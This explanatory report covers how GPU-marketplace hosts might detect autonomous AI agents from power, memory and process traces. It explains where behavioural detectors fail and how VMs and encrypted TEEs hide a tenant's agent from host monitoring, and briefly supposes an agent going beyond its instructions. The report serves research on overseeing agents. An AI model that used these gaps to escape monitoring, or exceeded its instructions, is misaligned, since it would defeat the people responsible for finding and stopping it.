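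People were trying to recognise unwelcome GPU work, such as cryptocurrency mining, before large language models became common. Miners of a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin look for a number that, combined with other data and put through a hash function, gives a result below a set target. There is no shortcut, so they try enormous numbers of candidates. The winner earns coins, which gives people a reason to mine secretly using other people's hardware and electricity.

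In 2019, Gangwal and colleagues used a processor's hardware counters to detect hidden mining, according to Rahman and Tajdari. Their classifiers included a random forest, like the one in the training study. They expected that miners could make themselves harder to detect by mining less, but would earn less. Hiding a training job involves a similar trade-off, because most disguises slow the training. Gargiulo and Kulp mention that other researchers have detected mining from the magnetic field around a GPU.

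Mining should be fairly easy to recognise on a rented GPU because it repeats the same search for hours or days, usually with steady power and little data moving in or out. But Rahman and Tajdari grouped their 36 mining runs with rendering, physics simulations and an idle GPU in an "other" category, so their classifier doesn't identify mining specifically, and they give no separate score for it. To detect mining, a host would have to train a classifier with mining as its own category, or use the readings as a reason to check the process list and network connections. Miners commonly work in pools, and a regular connection to a known pool's server is much better evidence than a steady power reading.

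A tenant may be entitled to mine on a rented GPU, depending on the marketplace's rules and who is really paying. If a host's rules forbid mining, the host only has to recognise the computation to know that the tenant has broken them.

### The kind of computation and the person behind it

Recognising the type of computation helps a host much less in identifying an autonomous agent. When the model runs in the host's container, as in arrangements (a) and (c), a perfect classifier would label the job as inference, but it would give the same label to a customer-service chatbot using the same model. An agent may use the GPU in bursts between idle periods, but these classifiers weren't built to distinguish one kind of inference from another.

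In arrangement (b), the readings show only what the agent uses the rented GPU for, if anything. If the agent starts a training job, the classifier may well recognise it as training, but the backward pass doesn't show who started the job, because it takes the same amount of computation for a student, a company or an agent.

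## How an agent's use of the machine differs from chat serving and training

Classifiers such as Rahman and Tajdari's put an agent's model and a chatbot's model in the same class, inference. To tell them apart, a host has to look at when the GPU is busy, when it is idle, and what the rest of the machine does while the GPU is idle. This pattern is fairly clear when a single agent has the machine to itself, but less clear when the agent shares a model with other users or runs its tools somewhere else.

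### One turn of an agent's loop

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug in a program, and its model and tools are in the same container, as in arrangement (a). One turn of its loop uses the hardware as follows:

1. The agent program sends the model its context, the full text of the task so far. The GPU processes these tokens together, in an arithmetic-heavy phase called prefill.
2. The model generates its reply one token at a time, in a phase called decode. Memory speed sets the pace, because the GPU has to read the model's weights again for every token.
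3. The reply contains a tool call, such as a command to run the project's tests. The computer's main processor runs the command, and the GPU has nothing to do.
4. The agent program adds the command and its output to the context and sends the longer context to the model.

A GPU typically draws 80% to 90% of its rated power during prefill and 40% to 60% during decode, according to *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026). The length of the pause in step 3 depends on the tool. *SAGA* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives typical times of 45 milliseconds for a file operation, 180 milliseconds for running code and 850 milliseconds for a web request. One code run in a hundred takes 28 seconds or more.

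Processing the whole context again on every turn would waste a lot of work. For each token, the model calculates numbers called keys and values, which it needs again whenever a later token refers back to that one. The server can keep them in GPU memory, in the key-value cache, and then process only the new tokens on the next turn. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the dimensions that Guo and colleagues give work out as:

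2 (key and value) × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

A context of about 32,000 tokens therefore takes up 10.7 GB. The host may not see this in NVML's figure for memory used, because servers such as vLLM normally reserve most of the GPU's memory when they start and fill it later.

The cache stays in memory during a tool call, while the agent isn't using the GPU. If another request needs the space, the server may delete the cache and rebuild it on the next turn with a long prefill. On a cluster of 32 GPUs with an older version of vLLM, Guo and colleagues found that coding agents spent 38% of their time rebuilding deleted caches. The same agent can therefore look quite different on a crowded server than on an empty one.

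### Power use by one coding agent

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, recorded this cycle on a server with two NVIDIA GPUs, each able to draw up to 600 W. They gave 50 programming tasks, one after another, to an agent running on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. Together, the GPUs drew about 800 W while the model was working and about 150 W during tool calls, and their utilisation swung between nearly 100% and nearly zero. The CPUs stayed busy during tool calls because they were running the tools. Almost half of the calls were shell commands and a quarter were file reads.

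Later turns tended to take longer and use more energy, while average power hardly changed. The researchers think this is because the context was growing.

They also used the same model in an ordinary chat server and had it solve maths problems one at a time. The energy figures below are for the whole server, and the agent's speed is calculated from its power and energy use.

| Work | Combined GPU power | Output tokens per second | Energy per output token |
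|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 1 request per second | 662 W | 401 | 2.96 J |
| Chat, 4 requests per second | 792 W | 1,158 | 1.15 J |
| Chat, 16 requests per second | 802 W | 1,494 | 0.92 J |
| Maths problems, one at a time | About 840 W | About 48 | 29.8 J |
| Coding agent, one task at a time | 785 W | About 24 | 58.4 J |

The agent's average of 785 W is well within the range for chat, so a host who looked only at hourly averages would see nothing unusual. If 800 W and 150 W are typical of the two phases, the average also implies that tool calls took up only about 2% of the time, so the host needs frequent readings to find the drops in power.

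The agent's energy use per token stands out much more, but mostly because its model server handles one request at a time. A busy server reads the model's weights once and uses them for many requests. The agent used 63 times as much energy per output token as the busiest chat server, while maths problems run one at a time without tools used 32 times as much. Tool calls and the growing context account for the remaining factor of two. One person with a private chatbot would probably also use far more energy per token than a busy server. The host would also need the token count from the model server, since a power reading doesn't include it.

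Luo and colleagues tested only one server and one model, so the wattages won't apply to other machines. The GPU should still alternate between busy and idle on those machines, as long as the agent has it to itself.

### Bursts of memory and processor use

An agent uses more of the machine's main memory when it runs tools. In the 144 Claude Code runs described earlier, Zheng and colleagues also recorded each container's memory and processor use once a second. Memory use started at about 185 MB, most of it for the agent program. Running tests or installing packages raised it to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for only a second or two.

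The largest burst, during tests of a medical imaging library, reached 4,060 MB in a run that averaged 264 MB. This is 15.4 times the average, but it comes from the most extreme task. For comparison, the researchers cite peaks of two to three times the average for web services, and almost no difference between peak and average for batch jobs.

The containers used an average of 13.2% of one processor core with a remote Claude model and 7.6% with a local GLM model. Brief peaks went above 175%, or nearly two cores.

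The images averaged 3.5 GB, which is large for a web service but ordinary for a batch job. The size is weak evidence about agents, because the images came from a benchmark that packages each software project with everything needed to test it. They didn't include the agent program, which the researchers mounted into each container from the host's disk.

The Claude runs used a remote model, as in arrangement (b). The GLM runs used arrangement (a), so the local GPU would have been busy between tool calls. Zheng and colleagues didn't publish GPU readings with the memory figures, so their data can't show how closely GPU and memory use alternate.

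Jumps in memory use were a better sign of tool calls in the Claude runs than in the GLM runs. In the Claude runs, 28.5% of the readings but 98.5% of the jumps that met the researchers' 300 MB threshold occurred during tool calls. In the GLM runs, the figures were 35.8% and 67.3%.

The researchers attribute the higher processor use with Claude to handling the remote service's replies. A simpler explanation is that the Claude runs were shorter, averaging 5.8 minutes against 10.8 for GLM. Multiplying average processor use by average run time gives nearly equal totals per task, 46 seconds of one core's time for Claude and 49 for GLM.

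The models also worked differently, with Claude handing some tasks to sub-agents and searching the web. Three runs of the same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions, so a host that recorded one run couldn't expect the next to match it.

The order of the work may be more consistent than the amount. Zheng and colleagues found that file reading was concentrated in the first 30% of a run and shell commands between 40% and 80%. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift from exploring to acting in Claude Code running with Qwen and Gemma models, though the shift was much weaker for research tasks. But human programmers also read code before they change and test it.

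### Long contexts and arithmetic per byte

The length of an agent's context can also change whether memory speed or arithmetic speed limits the GPU. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second and move 3.352 trillion bytes a second to or from its memory. Memory speed therefore limits jobs that need fewer than 295 operations for each byte moved, and arithmetic speed limits those that need more.

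*AgentPerfBench* (Lau, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calculated this ratio for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H100, with up to 80 requests at a time. The ratio reached at most 181 operations per byte for chat, 886 for agents that operate a graphical interface, 1,809 for agents that work in a terminal, and 2,409 for coding agents, or 13 times the figure for chat.

Agents read much more than they write, so their requests involve far more prefill than chat requests do. In the recordings behind the benchmark, a typical coding-agent request had 9,995 input tokens and 32 output tokens, while a typical single chat request had 187 and 299.

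The 2,409 figure comes from the model's dimensions and request lengths, not from measurements of the GPU. It also appears to treat the whole context as new on every turn, although a working cache makes it unnecessary to reprocess all of it. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on two H100s, the cache supplied 84.6% to 99.5% of the input. With that much cached, decode, the phase limited by memory speed, took 91% to 98.6% of the model's time. An agent on a server with enough memory therefore spends most of its model time in decode, as a chatbot does.

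The cache is much less effective when the server is overloaded. When the same researchers raised the number of terminal agents sharing a server from 15 to 20, the share of input found in the cache fell from 99% to 17%, and each agent's output slowed from 30 tokens a second to 17. Prefill took several times longer but still made up less than a tenth of each request's time. Even then, the long-context calculation would have poorly predicted what the GPU was doing from one second to the next.

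A host would have trouble measuring the ratio anyway, because NVML doesn't report it and profilers severely slow the tenant's job. Token counts are easier to get. vLLM, for example, keeps running totals of input and output tokens, which a host with root access to an ordinary container can read. Thousands of input tokens for every few dozen output tokens would be a reason to suspect an agent, but a program that sorts long documents into categories would produce similar totals.

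### Differences between kinds of agent

Most of the evidence so far comes from coding agents, and other agents can use a machine quite differently. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* compares three kinds of agent, all using a remote Gemini model. Its memory figures cover only the containers that ran the tools.

| Kind of agent | Where much of the time went | Average processor use | Average memory |
|---|---|---|---|
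| Answering questions from stored documents | Searching the documents locally (62%) | 86% | Up to 98 GB |
| Web search | Waiting for web services (49%) | 14% | About 13 GB |
| Coding | Waiting for the model; local commands took 39% | 22% | 2 to 73 MB |

The document agent always kept its search index in memory, so its average and peak memory were within 1% of each other. A host looking for the bursts that Zheng and colleagues recorded would miss it and might take it for a database. The coding agents' tool containers used less than the 185 MB that Claude Code's containers started with, because the program running the agent loop was in a separate container. The 185 MB baseline is therefore specific to one agent program and the way its containers were set up.

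In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found similar variety in ten agent applications. In five of them, the tools and their environments took at least about as much time as the model, and one session's tools could use up to 28 GB of memory. In logs from real services, sessions waited minutes or hours between steps while keeping their data in memory. During such a wait, a host would see an almost idle container.

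The length of the pauses also affects how often a host needs to take readings. Xia, Xu and colleagues studied more than 11,000 recorded sessions of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Idleness Is Relative* (2026). Between 44% and 72% of the gaps between model calls lasted less than two seconds, depending on the collection of sessions. These short gaps came in busy stretches, typically about 20 seconds long. The longer gaps made up 99% of the total waiting time and included waits for a person to reply or approve something.

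A host who read the GPU's power once a second would miss many of the short gaps. Long gaps are easy to find but harder to interpret, because an agent waiting for its owner looks much like a chatbot that nobody is using.

### Chatbots and training jobs that pause

A chat server with few users also works in bursts. Wilkins and colleagues sent requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100, averaging one every four seconds. The GPU's power draw rose when a request arrived and fell towards its idle level as requests finished. A host who saw only this power reading could easily mistake the chat server for an agent.

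Training jobs also pause. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded GPU power ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs, which train existing models further. Whenever a run saved a copy of the model, most computation stopped and power dropped to near idle. The training program set these drops at regular intervals, whereas the gaps in an agent's GPU use depend on how long each tool takes to run. An agent that repeatedly ran the same test could still produce fairly regular gaps.

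Activity elsewhere in the machine during a gap is more useful. If GPU power falls just as a new shell starts and memory use jumps, and the GPU resumes when the shell exits, a model is most likely waiting for a command's result. A chatbot waiting for its user wouldn't start a shell, and a training job saving its progress would mostly write to the disk. A person who asked a private model for code and then ran it by hand would produce a similar sequence, though usually with longer pauses for reading and typing.

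### Many sessions on one server

This alternation is clear only when one agent has the GPU to itself. Model servers usually combine requests from many users into a batch, so while one agent waits for a tool, the GPU works on someone else's request. Suppose each agent spends 30% of its time in tool calls, independently of the others. With *n* agents, the share of time in which all of them are waiting and the GPU has nothing to do is:

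idle share = 0.3ⁿ

If agents pause independently of one another, the gaps when none of them is using the GPU would take up 30% of the time with one agent, 9% with two and about 0.2% with five. *KAIROS* (Yuan, Chowdhury and Talati, 2026) describes a single H100 running a coding model for an average of 17 agents at once. With that many agents, the gaps would almost disappear under the same assumption.

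Power also levels off once the GPU is busy enough. In Luo and colleagues' tests, going from 4 to 16 chat requests a second added only 10 W. Past that point, extra users mainly slow everyone's replies, so the host can't estimate the number of running sessions from the power reading.

The server's own records may not separate the sessions either, because an agent's requests arrive as ordinary model requests that don't identify the agent. To manage agents individually, KAIROS has to start each one through a small program that adds an identifier to its requests. A host can't expect a tenant's software to add these identifiers.

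One difference that remains after batching is that agents' requests repeat more earlier input than chat requests do. *SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed two hours of requests to two large clusters that served a commercial coding agent. More than 80% of the input tokens repeated earlier input that a cache could supply, compared with 54% to 62% in an earlier study of chat. About 90% of this reuse happened within 100 seconds, because the agents sent their next request as soon as a tool had finished. Each request also contained the session's earlier messages, so the number of messages showed roughly how far the session had got.

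A host who could read a model server's cache statistics might therefore suspect that agents were using the server heavily. But both clusters served only agents. On a server with mixed traffic, the rate of reuse would presumably fall in between, and a chatbot that began every conversation with the same long instructions would also have a high rate.

### When the tools run on another machine

In arrangement (c), the host has only the model server, and the processor and memory bursts happen elsewhere. *Beyond Energy* (2026) used this arrangement in its experiments. Ten agent sessions ran at once in containers on separate cloud machines and reached the model through a relay. On the model's machine, a tool call appears only as a gap between requests, the same kind of gap a chatbot has while its user reads an answer.

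In arrangement (b), the host can see the tools' bursts of processor and memory use but not the model's GPU activity. Only arrangement (a) lets one host compare the GPU's pauses with the tools' activity.

### Performance studies and agent detection

The researchers who made these measurements wanted to make agents faster or cheaper to run, or to plan for their electricity use. None of them trained a classifier to distinguish agents from other workloads on a rented GPU machine, so they report no detection or false-alarm rates for the patterns they found. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of ways to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, describes the traces that autonomous agents leave in computing infrastructure as largely unexplored.

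Canale and Soulis come closest with their Agent Detector, but they tested it on a developer's workstation. Most of their test agents were short programs that imitated agents without making real calls to a model. They acknowledge that this made detection easier, because the imitations constantly showed the signs the detector looks for. Real agents may close their connections after a few seconds, start a new process for each command or wait for a user. Canale and Soulis also classify software that only runs a model as an "AI component" and don't expect a detector to flag it as an agent, so their agent scores don't cover a host in arrangement (c).

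## What virtual machines and encrypted memory hide from the host

Unlike a container, which shares the host's kernel, a virtual machine (VM) runs its own. This hides the VM's processes from the host's usual tools, but the host can still read its memory. The trusted execution environments (TEEs) that Akash and Lium offer are VMs with encrypted memory.

### Ordinary virtual machines

A VM usually appears in the host's process list as a single process belonging to the hypervisor, the software that runs VMs. The host can see how much memory and processor time this process uses, but not the shells, model servers or training workers inside the VM. The host's eBPF probes don't detect them either.

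Root on the host can still copy the VM's memory, though the copy is harder to interpret. The host's kernel doesn't track which program inside the VM is using which part of the memory, so to get a process list, an operator would have to find the VM kernel's own tables in the copy. The operator can search for readable text, such as a prompt, without those tables. The VM's disk is normally a file on the host's disk, which root can read unless the tenant has encrypted it. Even then, the key is in the VM's memory, which root can also read.

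The GPU readings are a bigger loss for the host. A host normally gives a VM a GPU through pass-through, which hands over the whole card. The host detaches NVIDIA's driver from the card and attaches vfio-pci, a Linux driver that only passes the device on. NVIDIA's driver then runs inside the VM, so the tenant can use nvidia-smi on the card but the host can't. The host therefore loses the nine counters that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needs.

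The host can still measure the whole machine's power draw, but the reading may be harder to compare with readings from other jobs. Tenants with direct access to a GPU can change its clock speeds and power limit, according to OctaSpace's *Virtual Machines (KVM)*, a guide for hosts on another GPU marketplace.

Vast.ai offers VMs as well as containers. Its page for tenants, *Virtual Machines*, recommends them for jobs that containers can't easily run, such as Docker itself or tools that trace processes. Every VM must start from one of Vast.ai's own images, so the image name reveals less about the job than a container's image name often does. The tenant still sets environment variables and ports through the platform, which writes the variables to a file inside the VM.

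Few tenants are likely to get this extra privacy. VMs are an optional beta feature on Vast.ai, which currently advises hosts against enabling them. Vast.ai's VMs work only with consumer GPUs, such as the RTX 4090 and 5090, and NVIDIA's confidential mode works only on certain data-centre GPUs, so a Vast.ai VM can't use that mode to protect its GPU work from the host.

### How a TEE works

AMD's technology for encrypted VMs is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is called TDX. With a GPU, the protection works roughly like this:

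1. The hypervisor starts a VM, and the processor encrypts the VM's memory with a key that the host can't read. If root copies the memory, the copy is scrambled.
2. When the hypervisor takes over from the VM, the processor also protects its registers, the small stores that hold the values it is working on. Otherwise the host could read secrets there.
3. NVIDIA's driver inside the VM agrees on a key with the GPU. It encrypts programs and data before they cross the connection between processor and GPU, and the GPU decrypts them on arrival.
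4. The tenant requests attestation, a signed report from the hardware on what is running, and checks it.
5. If the report is correct, the tenant sends the VM its passwords, private data or the key to an encrypted model.

*Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) explains that SEV-SNP treats the hypervisor as completely untrusted and protects the memory's integrity, which earlier versions of AMD's technology didn't do. The hypervisor still starts the VM and gives it processor time, so the host can always switch it off.

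The GPU's own memory isn't encrypted. According to Akash Network's *Confidential Compute via Kata Containers*, the specification for Akash's TEEs, the design treats this memory as physically secure because it is in the same package as the GPU chip. Firewalls inside the GPU restrict access to it.

Attestation begins when the tenant sends a nonce, a random value used only once. The processor signs a report containing the nonce, which shows that the report is new, and a measurement, which is a hash of the software the VM started with. The tenant checks the signature against AMD's or Intel's certificates and compares the measurement with the expected value. Each GPU produces its own report, which the tenant checks against NVIDIA's reference values. Intel's *GPU Attestation* recommends checking the processor and GPU together because the GPU's protection depends on the processor's.

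The tenant also needs to know that the connection leads to the VM in the report and not to some other program on the host. Akash Network's *Confidential Compute*, the current guide for tenants, gives a formula for this:

report data = SHA-512(public key of the TLS connection + nonce)

The plus sign means the VM joins the two values before hashing them. If the host passed on a genuine report but answered the tenant from another program, the key in the report wouldn't match the key of the connection.

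A VM can encrypt its memory without any of these checks, but the tenant then has to trust the host's claim that the memory is encrypted. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) doesn't count an encrypted VM as confidential computing unless it includes remote attestation.

Outside researchers have trouble checking the GPU's part of the design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) finds that NVIDIA has published few detailed specifications, although AI programs need no changes to use the feature. The conference talk *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* concludes that GPU confidential computing protects bulk data "but not always the context around it". For example, it encrypts the contents of certain messages between the driver and the GPU, but not the information about the queue that holds them.

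### Akash's one-line request

Akash introduced TEEs in the summer of 2026. To request one with a GPU, the tenant adds the line "tee: cpu-gpu" to the deployment file. The line becomes a requirement in the order, so only hosts with suitable hardware bid, and anyone who reads the order can see that the tenant wants a TEE. The alternative, "cpu", encrypts only the VM's main memory. If a tenant chooses it for a job that uses a GPU, the GPU stays in its ordinary mode.

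The winning host's software starts the job with Kata Containers, which runs a container inside a micro-VM, a small VM with its own kernel. Akash Network's 2025 proposal *Confidential Computing* explains this choice. An ordinary container would need special privileges to reach the attestation hardware, which would also give the tenant access to other tenants' containers. Full VMs would isolate tenants well but would be harder to manage with Kubernetes. Micro-VMs let tenants keep using container images.

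Osuri notes that Akash's TEEs turn off the GPU performance counters that profilers use, because someone could infer from them what a program is doing. The host also loses the simpler readings of power and utilisation, because the GPU is passed through to the micro-VM. In its guide for host operators, *Confidential Compute (TEE) Support*, Akash Network tells them not to install NVIDIA's drivers on the host.

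Encryption slows many jobs only slightly. Akash Network puts the overhead of memory encryption at about 1% to 5%, and the GPU's confidential mode may add more. On NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, the H100 and H200, encryption limits transfers between processor and GPU to about 4 GB a second, so a 16 GB model would need at least four seconds to load. The limit matters much less once the model is generating text.

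### Attestation and capacity on Akash

Osuri states that the Ollama demonstration shows isolation but doesn't perform attestation. The connection also lacked TLS, so the TEE hid the prompt in memory but not in transit.

Akash's documents differ on when a lease includes the attestation sidecar, a helper container that runs next to the tenant's program inside the micro-VM and collects the signed reports. According to the specification, the host's software adds one to every confidential job. According to the tenant guide, it does so unless the tenant turns the sidecar off. According to the host guide, the host must first enable the feature in its settings, and one passage describes the sidecar as something tenants request. Tenants should therefore check that the sidecar is there.

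Even then, the sidecar only supplies evidence. Akash's command-line tool, akt, can fetch a report but doesn't check its signature, certificates or measurement. The tenant has to pass the report to a separate verifier, such as the services that Intel and NVIDIA run. Osuri writes that Akash is working on tools to make this step part of normal deployment.

The attestation report may also not show which image the VM is running. The VM downloads the tenant's image after it starts, so a measurement taken at launch can't identify the image by itself. A tenant who wants proof that the right program is running needs an additional check.

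NVIDIA's software also checks the GPU from inside the micro-VM before the tenant's container starts. If this check fails, the container starts anyway, but programs in it can't use the GPU. This prevents the tenant from running a model on an unverified GPU, although the lease may still appear to work.

The specification is marked "Final", but the guides still describe the feature as experimental and subject to change without notice. The specification also lists an unresolved problem with GPUs on Intel machines, although the guides now list that combination as supported. Tenants would be wise to test it before using it.

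Osuri says capacity is in its early stages and warns that a tenant may receive no bids. The launch post doesn't give the number of hosts or GPUs. Akash Network's *Confidential Compute Hardware* lists only five suitable GPU models: the H100, H200, B100, B200 and GB200. The host also needs a fairly recent AMD EPYC or Intel Xeon server processor, so someone renting out a gaming computer can't offer a GPU TEE just by installing new software.

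### What an Akash host still receives

The host's software needs the image name to start the job, so the name stays in the host's Kubernetes records. The micro-VM downloads and unpacks the image in encrypted memory, but Akash doesn't yet support private registries for TEEs, so the host can download the same public image and read it. A tenant with a proprietary model therefore can't put unencrypted weights in the image without exposing them. One option is to include the weights encrypted and send the key after attestation.

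Environment variables pose a similar problem. The tenant still sends the manifest to the host's software, so a password in it would reach the host before the TEE existed. Phala's service encrypts the manifest's variables first, but neither the specification nor the guides describe a way to do this.

The host can very probably still see the tenant's printed output too. Akash's host guide includes an ordinary Kubernetes command for reading the sidecar's log to diagnose problems, even though the sidecar runs inside the TEE. The same command normally works for any container, including the tenant's.

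The host may also be able to read a tenant's web traffic. Akash Network's *SDL Advanced Features* explains that requests to a standard web port go through a gateway run by the host. If the tenant runs several copies of a program, the gateway chooses a copy for each request, even when several requests share a connection. To do this, the gateway must read the requests as separate messages, which suggests that any TLS encryption ends there, outside the TEE. A tenant who wants private requests should use a connection whose encryption ends inside the micro-VM.

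Files are better protected than in an ordinary container because the program's temporary files are in the micro-VM's encrypted memory, not on the host's disk. The memory request therefore also limits how much the program can store. The Ollama demonstration asks for 20 GB of disk, but in a TEE the image, the downloaded model and the running program all have to fit in its 16 GB of memory.

### Lium's confidential machines

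Lium puts its own rental software inside the encrypted VM, alongside the tenant's container. Lium's *Confidential Virtual Machine (CVM)* explains that the host can run the VM but gets no shell inside it. The page adds that Lium also forbids hosts to look into rentals on ordinary machines, where the design makes this possible.

On Akash the tenant has to arrange the check, whereas Lium's validators, the computers that test machines on its network, do it for every confidential machine. They examine a signed report from Intel's TDX and compare a hash of the VM's setup with a published value. If a host changes the software, the hash changes and the validators reject the machine. This is easier for tenants, but they have to rely on Lium's validators and on the software that starts their containers.

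Lium also differs in that a machine in normal service has no page showing live logs, according to the current version of its *Confidential Virtual Machine (CVM)*. A host can turn one on for testing, but this changes the hash, so validators reject the machine. The VM's data disk is also encrypted.

Machines that offer confidential VMs need an Intel processor with TDX and an NVIDIA Hopper or Blackwell data-centre GPU. Lium labels these machines in its listings, but its guide doesn't give a total. Lium also gives some hosts a financial reason to offer confidential VMs, since a machine with eight H200, B200 or B300 GPUs earns money while idle only if it offers a verified confidential VM, GPU profiling or GPU splitting.

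Manifold Labs describes a similar network, in which a VM on a provider's hardware can be decrypted and started only after it passes remote attestation.

### What remains visible

The table compares what root on the host can learn from an ordinary container, an ordinary VM with its own GPU, and a GPU TEE on Akash.

| Information | Ordinary container | Ordinary VM | Akash TEE with a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
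| Resources, price and duration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Image name and environment variables | Yes | Yes, but on Vast.ai the image is a standard one | Yes |
| Printed output | Yes | Only from the VM's disk or memory | Very probably |
| List of processes | Yes | Only by reconstructing it from memory | No |
| Contents of main memory | Yes | Yes, but harder to interpret | No |
| Temporary files | Yes | Yes, unless the tenant encrypts them | No |
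| GPU readings from NVIDIA's driver | Yes | No | No |
| Addresses, sizes and timing of connections | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total processor use and machine power | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Memory encryption does not protect network traffic, so the host can still analyse a VM's packets as it would an ordinary container's. Storage outside the VM also needs its own protection. enclaive's *Threat Model* notes that AMD strongly recommends full-disk encryption because its SEV technologies protect only data in use.

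The host can still measure the machine's power use because it supplies the electricity, and a wall meter shows when the machine is busy. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe measures electric current without relying on NVIDIA's driver, so a host with one might still be able to tell training from inference inside a TEE. However, confidential mode might change the readings enough that the classifier would need new training data.

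A malicious hypervisor can also observe indirect signs of what an encrypted VM is doing. *SNPeek*, AMD's response to research on these signs, classes them as already known and outside what SEV-SNP promises to prevent. AMD's newer Zen 5 processors hide some of them.

### Hosts with physical access

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers broke the protections of current Intel and AMD processors, which also broke the attestation of NVIDIA GPUs, according to SecurityWeek. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type are out of scope for its technology. AMD takes the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no fix.

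In the launch post, Osuri promises more than the chipmakers do, describing the data as inaccessible to "anyone with physical access to the infrastructure". Physical access matters more on a marketplace, where a host may have the server at home, than in a large cloud company's data centre, where guards and access controls keep most people away from the machines. The essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that attestation identifies the software on a machine but not who controls the machine.

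Physical access isn't always necessary, either. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes a flaw that let a malicious host defeat SEV-SNP without it. A TEE still stops an operator from reading a tenant's memory with standard tools, and it makes spying much harder for everyone else. It gives less assurance against a skilled host determined to get one valuable tenant's data.

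### Privacy for tenants and lost visibility for hosts

Many tenants have good reasons to want this protection. Osuri cites a medical network testing a diagnostic system on patient records and a company running a model whose weights are its main asset. Rules on handling such data may not allow a company to rely on an unknown operator's honesty, however cheap the GPU, but a TEE offers protection the company can verify. Osuri also mentions autonomous agents that handle clients' personal data, so an agent running in a TEE may well be working for a legitimate business.

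But the encryption protects tenants with harmful plans equally well. If a host receives a complaint that a rented machine is attacking other computers, and the tenant is using an ordinary container, the host can look for the responsible process, read its files and perhaps find the instructions an agent was following. With a TEE, the host can check the manifest, any logs and the network connections, and can end the lease, but it can't find out whether the tenant ordered the attack, an agent went beyond its instructions or an outsider broke into the tenant's program.

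The script that ends Akash leases by image name could still work, because the host can still see the name. But the host can't look inside the running VM to see what else the program has downloaded. It also can't make an exception for one suspicious tenant, because a TEE that the host could open on request wouldn't protect the hospital from the host.

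## Whether a host could identify an autonomous agent

A TEE leaves the host with little more than the manifest, the printed output and the network traffic. In an ordinary container the host can collect almost everything described so far, but it still has to work out what the evidence means. Three separate questions are easy to confuse:

- Is this AI? It is if a model runs in the container, or if a program there uses a model elsewhere.
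- Is it an agent? It is if software turns the model's output into actions, such as shell commands or purchases.
- Is any accountable person directing it? Someone is if they answer for the agent, set its task, and can follow its work and stop it.

A translation service is AI but not an agent, and a coding agent isn't autonomous if its owner approves every command.

Canale and Soulis define an agent in much the same way, without specifying who is in charge of it. That works for their purpose because they look for agents on company laptops, where the user account normally identifies an employee, but an account on Akash may be traced only to a wallet address.

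| Arrangement | Is this AI? | Is it an agent? | Is an accountable person directing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Agent and model in the container | Model files, an inference server, GPU readings | An agent program on the disk, lists of tools in the prompts, shells that start after the model's replies | Instructions, messages and approvals in the agent's files; logins |
| (b) Agent in the container, model elsewhere | Connections to a known model service, or a key for one | The same, but the prompts leave the machine encrypted, so the host has to copy them earlier | The same, plus the account behind the key, which the model company can look up and the host can't |
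| (c) Model in the container, agent elsewhere | Model files, an inference server, GPU readings | Lists of tools and tool results in the incoming requests | Whatever the requests happen to mention |

A host with root access can usually tell that an ordinary container is using AI. Identifying an agent takes more work, and in (c) the host would have to read the requests that people and programs send to the tenant's model. The host can't directly measure whether someone is in charge, and can judge this only from text and circumstances.

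### Behavioural twins

Detectors that look only at behaviour are attractive because a home-made agent may be a short script with no recognisable name. Canale and Soulis argue that behaviour alone isn't enough. They divide what an observer can see of a running program *p* into two parts:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β(p) is the program's behaviour: which processes start which, what they do with files, and the number, timing and size of their connections. ι(p) is its identity, meaning anything that names a particular software product or service, such as a publisher, package name, web address or address range. A generic name such as "python.exe" counts as behaviour because it doesn't point to a particular product.

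Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if:

β(a) = β(b) and ι(a) ≠ ι(b)

Suppose a detector *f* uses only β. It receives the same input for both programs, so f(a) = f(b). If *a* is an agent and *b* isn't, the detector either misses *a* or wrongly flags *b*. More training data wouldn't help, because the detector's input contains nothing that distinguishes the two programs.

Canale and Soulis built such pairs. In one, a Python script that imitates an agent keeps a connection open to Anthropic's model service, contacts it every five seconds and sends a command to a shell each time. The second script, an example of ordinary automation, differs only in that it connects to the Python package index, a public library of software.

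The proof is trivial, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge, so its practical importance depends on how common twins are. Exact twins are presumably rare outside a laboratory, but near twins are common on programmers' computers. Installing a package with npm, a tool for JavaScript programmers, can mean downloading files over an encrypted connection while running shell commands. A code editor with a built-in terminal does much the same. The more closely harmless programs resemble agents, the more of them a behavioural detector has to flag to catch the agents.

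The argument applies only to programs that match in every behaviour the detector measures. Canale and Soulis accept that richer features, such as the way a model's reply streams in, might distinguish real agents from real automation, but they tested only simpler rules.

### Testing Agent Detector

To test the argument, Canale and Soulis ran 24 small workloads on a Windows 11 laptop, five times each:

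- Twelve were synthetic agents. Most kept a connection to a real model service, using an invalid key, and sent harmless commands to a shell.
- Three were AI components that aren't agents by themselves, such as a program that calls a model but has no tools.
- Nine were harmless: three exact twins, five ordinary programming tasks, and a script that had inherited a setting for reaching a model service.

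They compared four detectors. One looked for the file names of known AI programs. Two used simple behavioural rules that flagged a program if it had an encrypted web connection and a shell running beneath it. The narrower rule applied only to scripting programs such as Python, and the broader one applied to any program.

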